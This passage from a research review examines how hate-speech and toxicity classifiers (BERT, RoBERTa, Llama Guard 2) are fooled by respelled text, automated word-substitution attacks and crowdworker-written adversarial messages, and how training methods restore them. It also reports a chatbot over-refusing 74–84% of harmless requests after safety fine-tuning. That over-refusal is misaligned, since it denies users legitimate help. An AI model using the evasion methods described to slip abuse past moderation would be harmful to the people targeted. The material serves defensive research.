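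They then trained two of the models on comments with 30% of the characters altered. They measured the result with the area under the ROC curve, the percentage chance that a model scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. The character-level model returned to 86.0, its level on undamaged text. A fragment-based model reached 84.5, 2.1 points below its own starting level. Training on altered text accounts for much of the recovery, and reading characters adds a little more. The altered set included both harmless and toxic comments, so the models couldn't treat respelling as a sign of abuse, the mistake BERT made after training on HateCheck.

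Training helps less with some alterations than with others. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) describes a dataset of disguised toxic text. A BERT-style model trained on it still misclassified 27% of texts respelled without changing the pronunciation, and 35% to 36% of those with disrupted spacing or inserted symbols.

### Switching off attention heads

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, tried to repair classifiers by changing their internal workings. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on Jigsaw's collection of human comments and on ToxiGen, which contains statements about 13 minority groups written by GPT-3. An automated attack with access to each model's internal calculations then replaced words in the test texts until the model changed its classification. The altered texts often keep their insults, so the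 attack exploits quirks of a particular model more than it hides the abuse. Llama Guard 2, a larger safety model, seldom misclassified the altered texts that BERT or RoBERTa got wrong.

BERT and RoBERTa each have 144 attention heads, the components that pass information between words. Furniturewala and Zubiaga looked for the heads that helped the attack succeed:

1. Set the output of one head to zero and leave the rest of the model unchanged.
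2. Run the model on the altered texts and calculate the average loss, which for each text is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct label.
3. Restore that head and repeat the test with each of the others.
4. Rank the heads by how much the loss falls without them, and switch off those at the top of the list.

For example, if removing a head raises *p* from 0.1 to 0.6, the loss for that text falls from 2.3 to 0.5, with no retraining.

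Switching off one attention head raised RoBERTa's accuracy on altered Jigsaw comments by 70.4 percentage points, from almost zero. BERT gained 50.5 points on Jigsaw, and both models gained about 24 on ToxiGen. In Llama Guard 2, switching off one of its 1,024 heads raised accuracy on altered ToxiGen statements from 3.3% to 40.6%. The starting figures are low because these tests include only texts on which the attack had succeeded. For BERT and RoBERTa, heads chosen using half of the altered texts worked about equally well on the other half.

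Furniturewala and Zubiaga compared this method with two kinds of retraining. Adversarial training shifts each training text's numerical representation in the direction that most increases the model's error, then trains the model to still give the correct label. Data augmentation adds altered texts with their correct labels, here one for every three originals. The table shows percentage accuracy on altered texts with two heads switched off.

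| Model and data | No defence | Heads off | Adversarial training | Data augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 0.0 | 66.0 | 42.7 | 65.8 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 0.0 | 73.1 | 69.0 | 59.1 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 0.2 | 29.1 | 35.0 | 45.3 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 0.0 | 29.8 | 38.7 | 58.9 |

The figures for adversarial training come from the best of ten passes through the data. On Jigsaw, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 69.0% after the first pass to 12.4% after the second.

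Switching off heads seems to work well on Jigsaw, but most of the comments tested were harmless. RoBERTa's accuracy on unaltered comments fell only from 94.5% to 93.9%, but only 7.9% of those comments were toxic, so a program that called everything harmless would have scored 92.1%. The altered comments were mostly harmless too, so many of the errors the method corrected were false positives.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga repeated the test with different shares of toxic text, which makes it possible to separate the two classes. For RoBERTa on Jigsaw, the gain on altered texts was 87.1 points when 10% were toxic and 9.9 points when 90% were. If *T* is the gain on toxic texts and *H* the gain on harmless ones, then:

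- 0.1*T* + 0.9*H* = 87.1
- 0.9*T* + 0.1*H* = 9.9

The solution is *H* ≈ 97 and *T* ≈ 0, so switching off the heads corrected nearly all the false positives but recovered almost none of the disguised abuse. The same calculation for unaltered comments gives a loss of about 41 points on toxic ones. The model appears to rely heavily on the two heads to detect toxicity, and without them it classifies far more comments as harmless.

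The smaller gain on ToxiGen is more useful. For RoBERTa, the calculation gives about 40 points on toxic statements and 26 on harmless ones, and accuracy on unaltered text changed by less than 2.5 points at any mixture. Furniturewala and Zubiaga didn't measure how switching off a head affects Llama Guard 2's performance on unaltered text. The effect may be small, because the heads that mattered most for the attack were not among the ten most important for ordinary classification.

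Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute augmentation's success on ToxiGen to how the models spread classification across their attention heads. On Jigsaw, RoBERTa relies so heavily on one head that removing it lowers its score by 11.6 points on a balanced set of unaltered comments. On ToxiGen, removing even the most important head lowers either model's score by less than 0.6 points. When classification depends on many heads, switching off one or two leaves others that the attack can still mislead, whereas retraining can adjust all of them. Augmentation also slightly raised accuracy on unaltered ToxiGen statements, but lowered it by 6 to 11 points on Jigsaw, where retraining may have disrupted the head the model depended on.

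The mix of labels probably contributed as well. Making a model more reluctant to call text toxic works well when most altered texts are harmless, as in Jigsaw, but much less well when about half are toxic, as in ToxiGen. Augmentation supplied altered examples of both classes, so the model could learn to correct both kinds of error. But those examples came from the same attack as the test, and they contained only small word changes, not the complete rewording found in SoftHateBench.

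## Build it, break it, fix it: training on what fooled the model

People can write new sentences to fool a classifier, whereas an automated attack alters existing ones. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, were the first to use people this way to improve an abuse classifier. They took the name from a software security method in which people look for holes in a program so that its developers can close them. Chung and Bright's rounds of adversarial replies are a later version of the same idea.

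The method has four steps.

1. Build it: fine-tune BERT on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, a tenth of them offensive.
2. Break it: ask crowdworkers for messages that they find offensive but the model labels safe.
3. Fix it: train a new model on the Wikipedia comments plus the messages that got through.
4. Repeat the last two steps with the new model.

A message counted as offensive if it would be out of place in a friendly chat with a new online acquaintance. Workers saw immediately how the model classified each message. They could earn up to five points, which had no cash value, with two tries at each. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original model and the latest one. Each of the three rounds produced 1,000 adversarial messages. For comparison, workers wrote another 3,000 offensive messages without trying to fool a model. These are called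 ordinary messages below.

Since all 6,000 messages were offensive, Dinan and colleagues added nine harmless messages for each one. These came from conversations in which pairs of crowdworkers got to know each other by discussing their interests. Two other workers confirmed that each of these messages was safe.

### What people write when they have a model to beat

Annotators examined 100 offensive messages from the first adversarial round and 100 ordinary ones, without knowing which were which. The table gives the percentage with each feature.

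| Feature | Ordinary | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 13 | 0 |
| Other offensive words, such as "idiot" | 12 | 5 |
| Negation | 12 | 23 |
| Figurative language | 11 | 19 |
| Needs knowledge of the world | 8 | 14 |
| Sarcasm | 3 | 6 |

With samples this small, the differences in sarcasm and figurative language could be due to chance. The result for negation is more reliable because Dinan and colleagues also counted the word "not" in all the messages. It appeared in 2.8% of the ordinary messages, 5.8% of the first adversarial round and 9.8% of the third. Profanity fell from 18.2% of the ordinary messages to 1.2% of the third round.

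Dinan and colleagues take the negation result as support for Hosseini and colleagues' finding that classifiers struggle with "not". But Perspective's errors were false positives, whereas the Wikipedia model missed offensive sentences that contained "not".

### Scores after three rounds

The table gives F1 for the offensive class. The models differ in the new messages added to their training data. Each test uses messages held back from training.

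| Test | Wikipedia only | Ordinary, 3 rounds | Adversarial, 1 round | Adversarial, 2 rounds | Adversarial, 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial round 1 | 0 | 68.6 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| Adversarial round 2 | 0 | 31.8 | 0 | 64.4 | 62.1 |
| Adversarial round 3 | 0 | 13.7 | 32.1 | 0 | 59.9 |
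| All adversarial rounds | 0 | 41.8 | 40.6 | 55.5 | 67.6 |

The zeros follow from how Dinan and colleagues collected the data. They kept a message only if the original model classified it as safe, so that model catches none of them. The round 1 model likewise scores zero on round 2, and the round 2 model scores zero on round 3, because those were the models that messages had to fool in each round. These zeros also lower the two models' totals, which are 40.6 and 55.5.

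It is fairer to compare the final adversarial model with the model trained on ordinary messages, since neither was a target in these rounds. The adversarial model detected 65% of the adversarial messages, compared with 29% for the model trained on ordinary messages. Most of that advantage comes from rounds 2 and 3. On round 1, the model trained on three rounds of ordinary messages had an F1 of 68.6, within ten points of the final adversarial model.

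However, the test messages come from the same three rounds as the adversarial model's training data, which favors that model. The workers' success rate is better evidence of resistance to new attacks. In the first round, 74% of their messages fooled the model. In the second, 31% fooled both models, and in the third, 18% did. The original model almost never caught a message the newer one missed, so requiring workers to fool both models can't explain the decline.

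### More false alarms

The fall on the Wikipedia test, from 83.3 to 78.0, consists entirely of extra false positives. Per 100 offensive comments in the test, the published precision and recall imply the following:

- The original model caught 82 and wrongly flagged 14 harmless comments.
- The model trained on ordinary messages caught 82 and wrongly flagged 18.
- The final adversarial model caught 86 and wrongly flagged 35.

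By the same calculation, of 2,700 harmless messages from the friendly chat, the original model flagged 37, the model trained on ordinary messages flagged 26, and the final adversarial model flagged 82. The last two had trained on the same amount of friendly chat and the same number of offensive messages, so the increase must come from the kind of offensive message or from how Dinan and colleagues tuned the model to it.

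Tuning may explain part of it. After training, the researchers adjusted the model's bias, which has the same effect as moving the threshold, to get the best F1 on the new messages. Adversarial messages look harmless to a classifier, so catching them probably required a lower threshold, which would also flag more harmless comments.

A later classifier trained on the Wikipedia comments and both kinds of new message had a similar tendency. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) compared it with Perspective on 500 messages from conversations between people and chatbots. The published rates imply that the classifier caught 107 of 217 unsafe messages and wrongly flagged 45 of 283 safe ones, while Perspective caught 75 and wrongly flagged 16.

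A better model can hide this loss. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, trained a transformer on the same three sources after pretraining it on Reddit conversations. It scored 85.0 on the Wikipedia test and 80.4 on the adversarial one, beating the original model on both. But they didn't report a version trained on Wikipedia alone, which might have scored even higher on the Wikipedia test.

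### Whether the gains carry over

Dinan and colleagues' experiment didn't test on messages from a new source, so it can't show whether adversarial messages are better training data for detecting abuse in general. The best-controlled comparison comes from question answering. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions either with a bonus for fooling a model or with no model present. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests but worse on a collection of 12 datasets from other sources.

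More rounds might help. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) ran 20 rounds, also on a task other than abuse detection. Ordinary examples gave the highest accuracy over the first four rounds, but adversarial examples did in the long run. Even then, the adversarial data didn't reliably improve results on data from other sources.

There is less evidence for abuse classifiers. When Paschalides and colleagues tested trained classifiers, the only successful transfer between datasets was the DistilBERT model that did well on HateCheck after training on adversarial texts. They point out that people wrote both datasets to probe classifiers, so the result resembles what Kaushik and colleagues found on adversarial test sets.

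### A round with conversation

Dinan and colleagues ran one more round in which workers saw part of a friendly conversation and had to continue it with an offensive reply. The final adversarial model, which read only the reply, was easy to fool again: 77% of the messages got past both it and the original model. Workers could now suggest something offensive without stating it. When a person said they loved to read, one worker replied, "reading the menu doesnt count".

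Dinan and colleagues collected 3,000 of these replies, trained new models on 2,400 of them and kept the rest for tuning and testing. BERT reached an average F1 of 66.4 with both the conversation and the reply as input, and 59.0 with the reply alone. A marker separated the conversation from the reply. A simpler model that averages word representations did worse with the conversation (23.6) than without it (37.1), probably because the extra words reduced the reply's weight in the average.

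The score of 59.0 is surprisingly high for replies that are supposed to depend on context. Some were probably rude enough to be recognized as abuse on their own. All the harmless replies came from friendly chat, so the model may also have learned to tell that style from the style of people trying to beat a classifier.

*On the Safety of Conversational Models* (2021) later reported that replies unsafe only in context still easily fooled existing detectors, including one from Dinan and colleagues' project. Training first on single messages made a model worse at recognizing such replies.

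Xu and colleagues had workers try to goad a chatbot into saying something unsafe, rather than try to fool a classifier. They labelled every message in these conversations, about 40% of them offensive, so the harmless examples came from the same tense exchanges as the offensive ones. A classifier trained with this data scored an F1 of 80.8 on held-out conversations of the same kind, compared with at most 61.5 for classifiers trained without it.

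### Only one kind of mistake

In the original design, workers could submit only offensive messages that the model classified as safe. "[IDENTITY] are not human" could therefore enter the training data, but a worker who noticed that the model flagged the harmless sentence "[IDENTITY] are not disgusting" had no way to submit it. As a result, the process could not collect false positives like those that Hosseini and colleagues had found two years earlier.

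The friendly chat doesn't fill this gap. It surely contains "not" in sentences like "I do not eat meat", so a model can't treat the word alone as a sign of offence. But people chatting pleasantly have little reason to deny an insult or quote one. A model can therefore learn from the data that an offensive sentence may contain "not", but it gets hardly any examples of "not" making a sentence harmless. This is an inference from how Dinan and colleagues built the data, as they didn't test their models on negated insults.

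*Anticipating Safety Issues* reports that the later classifier flagged a chatbot's remark that it was "not much of a wine drinker" and preferred whiskey. The paper gives the mention of alcohol to a stranger as the likely reason, and one example can't show whether "not" played any part.

A German experiment tests the problem more directly. Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, collected hard examples in four ways:

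- Annotators wrote texts of either label to fool a classifier.
- They checked translations of English adversarial texts that the classifier got wrong.
- They checked newspaper sentences that it flagged as hateful.
- They edited difficult texts so that the correct label changed.

Goldzycher and colleagues then added 800 examples from one source at a time to ordinary German training data and tested each resulting model on the German version of HateCheck. The table gives the percentage of sentences each model labelled correctly, calculated from the published changes. A model that always gives the same answer averages 50%.

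| Added examples | Share hateful | Hateful negation | Negated hate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83 | 24 | 54 |
| Written to fool the model | 46 | 77 | 55 | 66 |
| Translated | 74 | 100 | 1 | 51 |
| Newspaper sentences | 2 | 64 | 63 | 63 |
| Edited to change the label | 39 | 48 | 79 | 64 |
| Mixture of all four | 42 | 86 | 79 | 83 |

After training on the mostly hateful translations, the model labelled nearly every sentence in both negation tests as hateful. One would expect this from one-sided data, but the errors went well beyond negation. Accuracy on neutral statements about groups fell from 36% to 4%. Goldzycher and colleagues blame the large share of hateful examples. Dinan and colleagues kept that share at 10% by adding friendly chat, so their models may have had less of this problem.

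Training on texts edited to change their label produced the opposite bias, and the model missed half of the hateful negations. Only the mixture did well on both tests. Using all 7,701 training examples from the same mixture instead of 800 raised accuracy on hateful negation to 94% but lowered it on negated hate to 58%.

Tests with machine-altered text isolate the effect of harmless training examples more cleanly. *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024) retrained Detoxify on toxic comments that programs had altered to look harmless to a classifier. The retrained model missed 23% of such comments, down from 54%, but it flagged 23.0% of harmless altered texts, up from 1.6%. Adding about 1,500 altered harmless texts to the training data, repeated often enough to balance the toxic ones, cut the false positive rate to 4.0%, and the model still missed only 23% of the toxic comments. The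 false positive rates are consistent with a test of just 126 texts, of which the three versions flagged two, 29 and five, but the drop from 29 to five is still far too large to be chance.

Chatbots can develop the same problem when they learn to refuse dangerous requests. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), training an 8-billion-parameter model only on disguised harmful requests cut the success rate of one set of attacks from 11.5% to between 2% and 3%. But the model then refused 74–84% of harmless requests written in the same style, up from 20–22%.

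Abuse researchers had a remedy by 2020, when Vidgen and colleagues had annotators write harmless denials as counterparts to hateful sentences.

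## Four rounds of adversarial writing with contrast pairs

Vidgen and colleagues combined adversarial data collection with contrast pairs, pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels. Between September 2020 and January 2021, 20 trained annotators wrote 41,255 texts in four rounds, 54% of them hateful. Unlike Dinan and colleagues' workers, these annotators could also submit harmless texts that the model flagged, so the process collected both false positives and false negatives.

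The model was RoBERTa in every round. The first version, M1, was trained on 468,928 entries from 11 earlier datasets, and 22% of the entries were labelled hateful or toxic. After each of the first three rounds, Vidgen and colleagues added that round's texts to the training data and trained the next version. Annotators tried to fool the last version, M4, in round 4, so its training data included texts from only the first three rounds.

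### Instructions for each round

| Round | Instructions | Texts | Hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fool the model in any way you can | 11,157 | 65% |
| 2 | Write on set themes that earlier research had found difficult for classifiers | 9,996 | 50% |
| 3 | Find real hateful posts and write substantially changed versions | 9,950 | 50% |
| 4 | Do the same for one assigned target group, and look for difficult harmless texts about it | 10,152 | 50% |

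From round 2 on, half the texts in each round were edits of other texts that reversed the label.

Round 2 had 22 themes, ten hateful and 12 harmless. Nine of them concern negation, counter-speech, irony or spelling.

| Theme | Label |
|---|---|
| A neutral or friendly opening that a later clause undermines | Hateful |
| A denial that a group has some trait | Harmless |
| Counter-speech by a member of the group under attack | Harmless |
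| Counter-speech by somebody outside the group | Harmless |
| Positive words that express hate, such as "I just love it when" a group leaves | Hateful |
| Rhetorical questions | Hateful |
| Words with swapped characters | Hateful |
| Words with repeated letters | Hateful |
| Words with spaces between the letters | Hateful |

No theme is called irony, but the one about positive words comes close. The spelling themes cover only hateful text, and the counter-speech themes cover only harmless text. HateCheck has the same imbalance, and training on it led BERT to treat spaced-out letters as a sign of hate. The edits may have partly corrected the imbalance here. Annotators had to change as little as possible, so the harmless counterpart of a respelled insult could keep the respelling.

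Annotators reversed labels by changing the target from a protected group to, say, the local council, replacing hostility with praise, denying the attack, or quoting and commenting on it. The table shows a pair for each of the last two methods. The harmless sentence in the first pair comes from Vidgen and colleagues, and the second pair is invented.

| Method | Hateful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | [IDENTITY] are a threat to the UK | [IDENTITY] are not a threat to the UK |
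| Quotation | [IDENTITY] ruin every town they move to | "[IDENTITY] ruin every town they move to" is what he told my daughter, and she cried |

In each pair, the hostile words appear once under each label, so they no longer help a model predict the label. A word-count model would learn nothing about "threat" from the first pair. It could learn only from the difference between the two sentences, though it might then rely on "not" as a new shortcut.

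### Templates and annotators' habits

In round 2, some annotators relied on templates such as "[IDENTITY] are [negative attribute]" and changed only the group. This let them cover many groups quickly and repeatedly exploit a weakness they had found in the model. But a model can easily learn a template that appears many times, so Vidgen and colleagues banned templates. Other annotators wrote unrealistic texts to fit their themes, so they also revised the guidelines to stress realism.

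The third problem was that the model learned the habits of particular annotators. It scored well on test texts by annotators who had also written training texts, but substantially worse on texts by annotators it had not seen. Vidgen and colleagues therefore rebuilt the test sets so that about half of each came from annotators who were absent from the training data.

The published scores allow a rough estimate of this effect. In round 2, M4 had a macro F1 of 85.3 on the tuning set, which contained only texts by familiar annotators, and 78.0 on the test set, which also included texts by unfamiliar ones. If it did equally well on familiar annotators in both sets, it scored about 71 on the unfamiliar ones. The gap between the two sets was only 1.6 points in round 3 and 0.5 in round 4, so banning templates may have helped. But each test set had only one to four unfamiliar annotators, and their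 texts may have been easier in later rounds.

### Which errors became rarer

The table shows the percentage of texts that fooled the model in each round.

| Round | All texts | Hateful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7 | 49.2 | 64.6 |
| 2 | 34.3 | 29.7 | 38.9 |
| 3 | 27.8 | 35.1 | 20.5 |
| 4 | 27.7 | 31.7 | 23.7 |

The paper's text swaps the error rates for hateful and harmless texts in rounds 1 and 4, so this report uses the paper's table, which is correct. Round 1 had 7,197 hateful and 3,960 harmless texts. Weighting the table's error rates by these counts gives the published overall rate of 54.7%, while the swapped rates would give 59.1%. For round 4, the error rates for five types of hate average about 32%, which matches the table's rate for hateful texts.

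After round 2, the model improved only on harmless texts. Hateful texts fooled it slightly more often in round 4 than in round 2, partly because annotators wrote more subtle ones. The share of hateful texts labelled as animosity (implicit abuse) rose from 15% to 29%. Over rounds 2 to 4, 46% of animosity texts fooled the model, compared with 18% of threats.

The drop between rounds 1 and 2 is hard to interpret. In round 1, annotators saw immediately whether each text had fooled the model, but they made the later edits without this feedback. That change alone might have lowered the total, even if the model had stayed the same. But annotators also became more skilled with practice, which would make the later figures understate the model's progress.

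### Separating the causes

Testing every version on the same texts avoids these problems. The table gives macro F1 on the test set from each round. Random guessing on a balanced test would score about 50.

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 (11 earlier datasets) | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| M2 (M1's data and round 1) | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
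| M3 (M2's data and round 2) | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| M4 (M3's data and round 3) | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |
| Round 1 only | 92.2 | 62.9 | 47.7 | 52.4 |
| Round 2 only | 80.7 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.9 |

On round 4 texts, the score rose from 60.9 for M1 to 76.0 for M4. The first round of free adversarial writing added nothing, round 2 added 14 points, and round 3 added about one.

The amount of data can't explain the jump, because round 1 was larger than round 2. A model trained on about 8,000 texts from round 2 alone did as well on round 4 as M3, which had trained on all the data up to that point.

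But round 2 introduced several changes at once, and any of them could have produced part of the gain. It added the edits and the themes, and it had equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. Checking also became stricter. In round 1, one other annotator checked each text. In round 2, three to five people checked every original text that the model had misclassified, and experts reviewed 760 disputed cases. Annotators also began recording the type and target of hate, but the models learned only whether a text was hateful, so these labels could have helped only indirectly, for example by making annotators more careful.

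Training data with edits has an advantage in these tests because half the texts in the round 2, 3 and 4 test sets are also edits. Vidgen and colleagues suggest training on original texts and testing on edits, and vice versa, but leave this for future work.

### The HateCheck results

On HateCheck, a test that doesn't come from the same annotators, accuracy rose from about 60% for M1 to 95% for M4. M4 was right on 95% of the hateful sentences and 93% of the harmless ones. Perspective's overall accuracy had been 77%.

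M2 correctly classified 91% of the hateful sentences and 67% of the harmless ones, or about 84% overall. Free adversarial writing therefore produced about two-thirds of the total gain. That gain came only from catching more hate, as M2 was slightly worse than M1 on harmless sentences. The false positive rate fell from 33% to 7% only after rounds 2 and 3 added edits and harmless themes.

Dinan and colleagues' experiment had a similar result. Here annotators could submit false positives, and 35% of the round 1 texts were harmless, but this wasn't enough to reduce false positives on HateCheck.

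The 93% probably overstates how well M4 would handle new harmless sentences. The round 2 themes include denials, counter-speech, harmless swearing and abuse of objects and individuals, all of which HateCheck tests. Vidgen also helped create HateCheck. He and his colleagues acknowledge that the themes exploit similar weaknesses and that the test may not be fully independent. They found only 21 sentences that appear in both datasets once capital letters and punctuation are ignored, but that count leaves out sentences that share a template and differ in one word. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that training on such near-copies can raise a HateCheck score.

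### A second trial in German

The German experiment by Goldzycher and colleagues comes closer to separating the effects of different kinds of data. Their dataset, GAHD, contains 10,996 texts, 42% of them hateful. Seven annotators worked 30 hours each, and two more joined for the last round. Annotators wrote freely in the first round. The researchers then turned to translations, newspaper sentences and edits, because inventing texts is slow and individual annotators run out of ideas.

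The translated texts came from Vidgen and colleagues' dataset. To select the newspaper sentences, the researchers ran the model on a million of them, and it flagged 8,056 as hateful. Annotators checked 3,227 of these, starting with the ones the model was most confident about, and fewer than 50 were hateful. Finding false positives this way takes much less effort than writing them. For the edits, each annotator received about 300 difficult texts from earlier rounds.

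Training on all four rounds raised macro F1 on GAHD's test set from 62.3 to 82.2, with a similar gain on the German version of HateCheck. The score on ordinary web comments dropped slightly.

The samples of 800 texts that had such different effects on negation also had different effects on other parts of German HateCheck. The table gives accuracy in percent, calculated from the published changes.

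| Added training texts | Counter-speech that quotes hate | Direct threats | Hate with added spaces | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 94 | 48 | 77 |
| 800 written freely | 43 | 86 | 32 | 80 |
| 800 translated | 32 | 99 | 88 | 78 |
| 800 newspaper sentences | 55 | 67 | 28 | 75 |
| 800 edits | 66 | 56 | 29 | 78 |
| 800 from all four rounds | 82 | 87 | 45 | 87 |
| All 7,701 training texts | 70 | 94 | 70 | 89 |

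Training on edits more than doubled accuracy on counter-speech, but the model then missed 44% of direct threats, up from 6%. Training on free writing improved accuracy on counter-speech less but also harmed threat detection less. Overall accuracy was nearly the same for both. The mixed sample did far better than either, and its 800 texts produced most of the gain from using all 7,701. The full training set restored accuracy on threats, but accuracy on counter-speech was 12 points lower than with the mixed sample.

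However, this experiment doesn't really test contrast pairs. Most of the originals were in earlier rounds, so the sample of edits usually contained only one half of each pair. The missing halves may explain why this sample pushed the model toward calling texts harmless. The mixed sample would contain only a handful of complete pairs by chance, so its success must come mainly from variety. No experiment on either dataset has yet shown whether a model learns more from 400 complete pairs than from 800 unrelated texts that are equally difficult.

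In Goldzycher and colleagues' first round, some texts quoted hate without showing what the writer thought of it, and annotators disagreed about how to label them. The researchers then asked for a subtle hint of the writer's position in every such text. This made the labels more consistent, but it also left GAHD with fewer of the ambiguous quotations that moderators encounter on real sites.

### Pooling 36 existing datasets

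Adversarial writing needs trained staff and a system that returns the model's answer within moments. Reusing published datasets is cheaper. *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (2023) combined several, mainly from Twitter. *From Specialization to Generalization* uses a much larger pool of 36 English datasets, with 649,761 examples, to tune HIPPO, a version of the open language model Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. Training took about a day on one Nvidia H100 chip.

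Datasets often use different labels, and earlier pooled datasets reduced them all to hateful or not hateful. HIPPO instead learned to answer questions based on each dataset's own labels, such as whether a text is offensive or which group it targets, so a text can be offensive in one dataset without counting as hateful in another.

The table compares average scores for the untuned model, models tuned on one dataset at a time, HIPPO, and versions of HIPPO trained without the dataset used for the test. The second row is calculated from the published scores for the five tasks in which the model only decides whether a text is misogynous, sexist, hateful or offensive.

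| Tasks | Untuned | One dataset | Pool without test dataset | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 50.4 | 68.0 | 56.4 | 70.3 |
| Five yes-or-no tasks | 67.4 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 78.2 |

On the yes-or-no tasks, training on the pooled datasets scored only about one point higher than training on each dataset separately. The column that leaves the test dataset out of training is a better guide for a platform with no labelled posts of its own. In that column, about half the gain from tuning remained on the yes-or-no tasks, and less than a third remained across all 17 tasks.

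Conflicting definitions across datasets account for some of the lost performance. When HIPPO had not trained on the test dataset, it did worse than the untuned model on six tasks, three of which involve deciding whether abuse is targeted. One dataset counts only abuse of individuals as targeted, while another includes abuse of groups. More data can't resolve this disagreement unless the model can identify which definition applies.

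Vidgen and colleagues' adversarial texts are not among the 36 datasets, so HIPPO's results don't show how the two approaches compare. M1 allows an indirect comparison. It was trained on 11 pooled datasets and classified only 60% of HateCheck correctly. Adding about 25,000 training texts from three adversarial rounds raised this to 95%. The new texts evidently supplied something the earlier datasets lacked, even allowing for the overlap between the themes and HateCheck. A newer model that keeps the datasets' labels separate might learn more from the same pool.

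On HateCheck in languages other than English, HIPPO was nearly perfect on harmless sentences but poor on slurs, and its overall accuracy was lower than the untuned model's. The researchers suggest that its pretraining data included more harmless text in those languages. The same pattern would appear if the model had become less likely to flag anything in them.

Synthetic data is another cheap option. *PersonaHate* (2026) reports fairly stable results on four benchmarks after training classifiers on about 67,000 generated texts covering 34 groups, but it describes poor transfer between datasets as a common failure of hate speech classifiers.

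### From written examples to ordinary tweets

Tests on other research datasets moderately support adversarial writing. In *DefVerify* (2024), a model trained on Vidgen and colleagues' texts found more of the hate in other datasets than models trained on any of the alternatives. But this comparison counted only hateful texts, so a model that flagged too much would also have done well. Shen and colleagues observed that classifiers trained with people in the loop, or on several datasets, generally did better on unfamiliar data. By contrast, *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) found that training on a different collection, IHC, seemed to transfer best to other datasets.

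Tonneau and colleagues collected random tweets, which are a much harder test. They ran both M4 and a classifier trained on GAHD. The table gives average precision in percent, with 95% confidence intervals for the random tweets. For Perspective on English research datasets, the paper gives 52.9 in one place and 58.9 in another.

| Test | M4, English | Perspective, English | GAHD model, German | Perspective, German |
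|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | 98.7 | 95.1 | 97.2 | 96.0 |
| Research datasets | 55.3 | 52.9 or 58.9 | 64.3 | 53.6 |
| Random tweets | 4.2 ± 2.2 | 10.1 ± 3.5 | 19.3 ± 5.0 | 18.8 ± 4.4 |

M4 was better than Perspective on HateCheck but worse on random English tweets. The English sample had only about 80 hateful tweets, so the intervals are wide, but a separate sample from the United States gave the same result, with an average precision of 3.1 ± 0.9 for M4 and 12.3 ± 3.4 for Perspective. Only 0.4% of the English tweets were hateful, so ranking them at random would score about 0.4. M4 scored about ten times that but was still of little practical use. Moving its threshold wouldn't help, because average precision depends only on how a model ranks the tweets.

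Different definitions of hate may explain some of the failure. Tonneau and colleagues count attacks on political groups, such as "[PARTY] are vermin", as hate, and these were among the most common kinds in the English and US samples. Vidgen and colleagues' annotators worked from a list of target groups that included no political ones. They also wrote harmless texts attacking institutions and ideologies, which may have taught M4 to ignore political hostility. But the GAHD model matched Perspective on the German sample, where 66% of the hate was political. It also scored more than twice as high as the next-best open German classifier, which reached 8.5.

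Tonneau and colleagues didn't test either model as it was before adversarial training, so we can't tell from M4's low score or the GAHD model's better one whether adversarial texts made the models worse or better at classifying ordinary tweets.

The evidence is clearer for training on posts from the place where a classifier will be used. *NaijaHate* (2024) tested models on random Nigerian tweets. Training on the study's own Nigerian tweets gave an average precision of 34%, compared with 4.3% for training on existing American and Nigerian datasets. That gap is much larger than any between M4 and Perspective, so a platform would probably gain more from labelling a sample of its own posts than from relying on adversarial texts alone.

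## Editing sexist sentences until they are harmless

Vidgen and colleagues introduced edits at the same time as set themes and stricter checking, so their results can't show how much the edits contributed. Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020) tested edits more directly in *Unsex me here*. They asked crowdworkers to make sexist messages non-sexist with as few changes as possible, then trained classifiers with and without the edited versions.

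### Collecting and checking the edits

Most of the messages came from Twitter. They included tweets that Waseem and Hovy had labelled sexist and a collection of tweets showing "benevolent" sexism, which praises women in ways that imply they need men's protection. Samory and colleagues also collected new tweets containing the phrase "call me sexist, but". They deleted the phrase before labelling, because a pilot study showed that it made people more likely to judge the rest of the tweet sexist. Finally, they took 764 statements from psychological questionnaires about attitudes to men and women.

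Five crowdworkers labelled each message, using a guide that covered both sexist opinions and sexist insults. A message counted as sexist if at least three of them labelled it sexist. Only 278 of the 678 tweets sampled from Waseem and Hovy's sexist category (41%) did. Some of the others were hostile for unrelated reasons, such as one whose writer hoped that somebody called Kat would get hit by a bus.

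Workers then edited the sexist messages for 20 cents per edit. The new version had to make sense and leave harmless parts untouched. For example, a worker could edit "women are usually not as smart as men" by deleting "not" or replacing "smart" with "tall".

The workers produced 2,247 edits of 1,303 messages. Crowdworkers labelled the edits using the same procedure as for the originals, and Samory and colleagues discarded the 2.3% that still counted as sexist.

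### Replacing half of the harmless class

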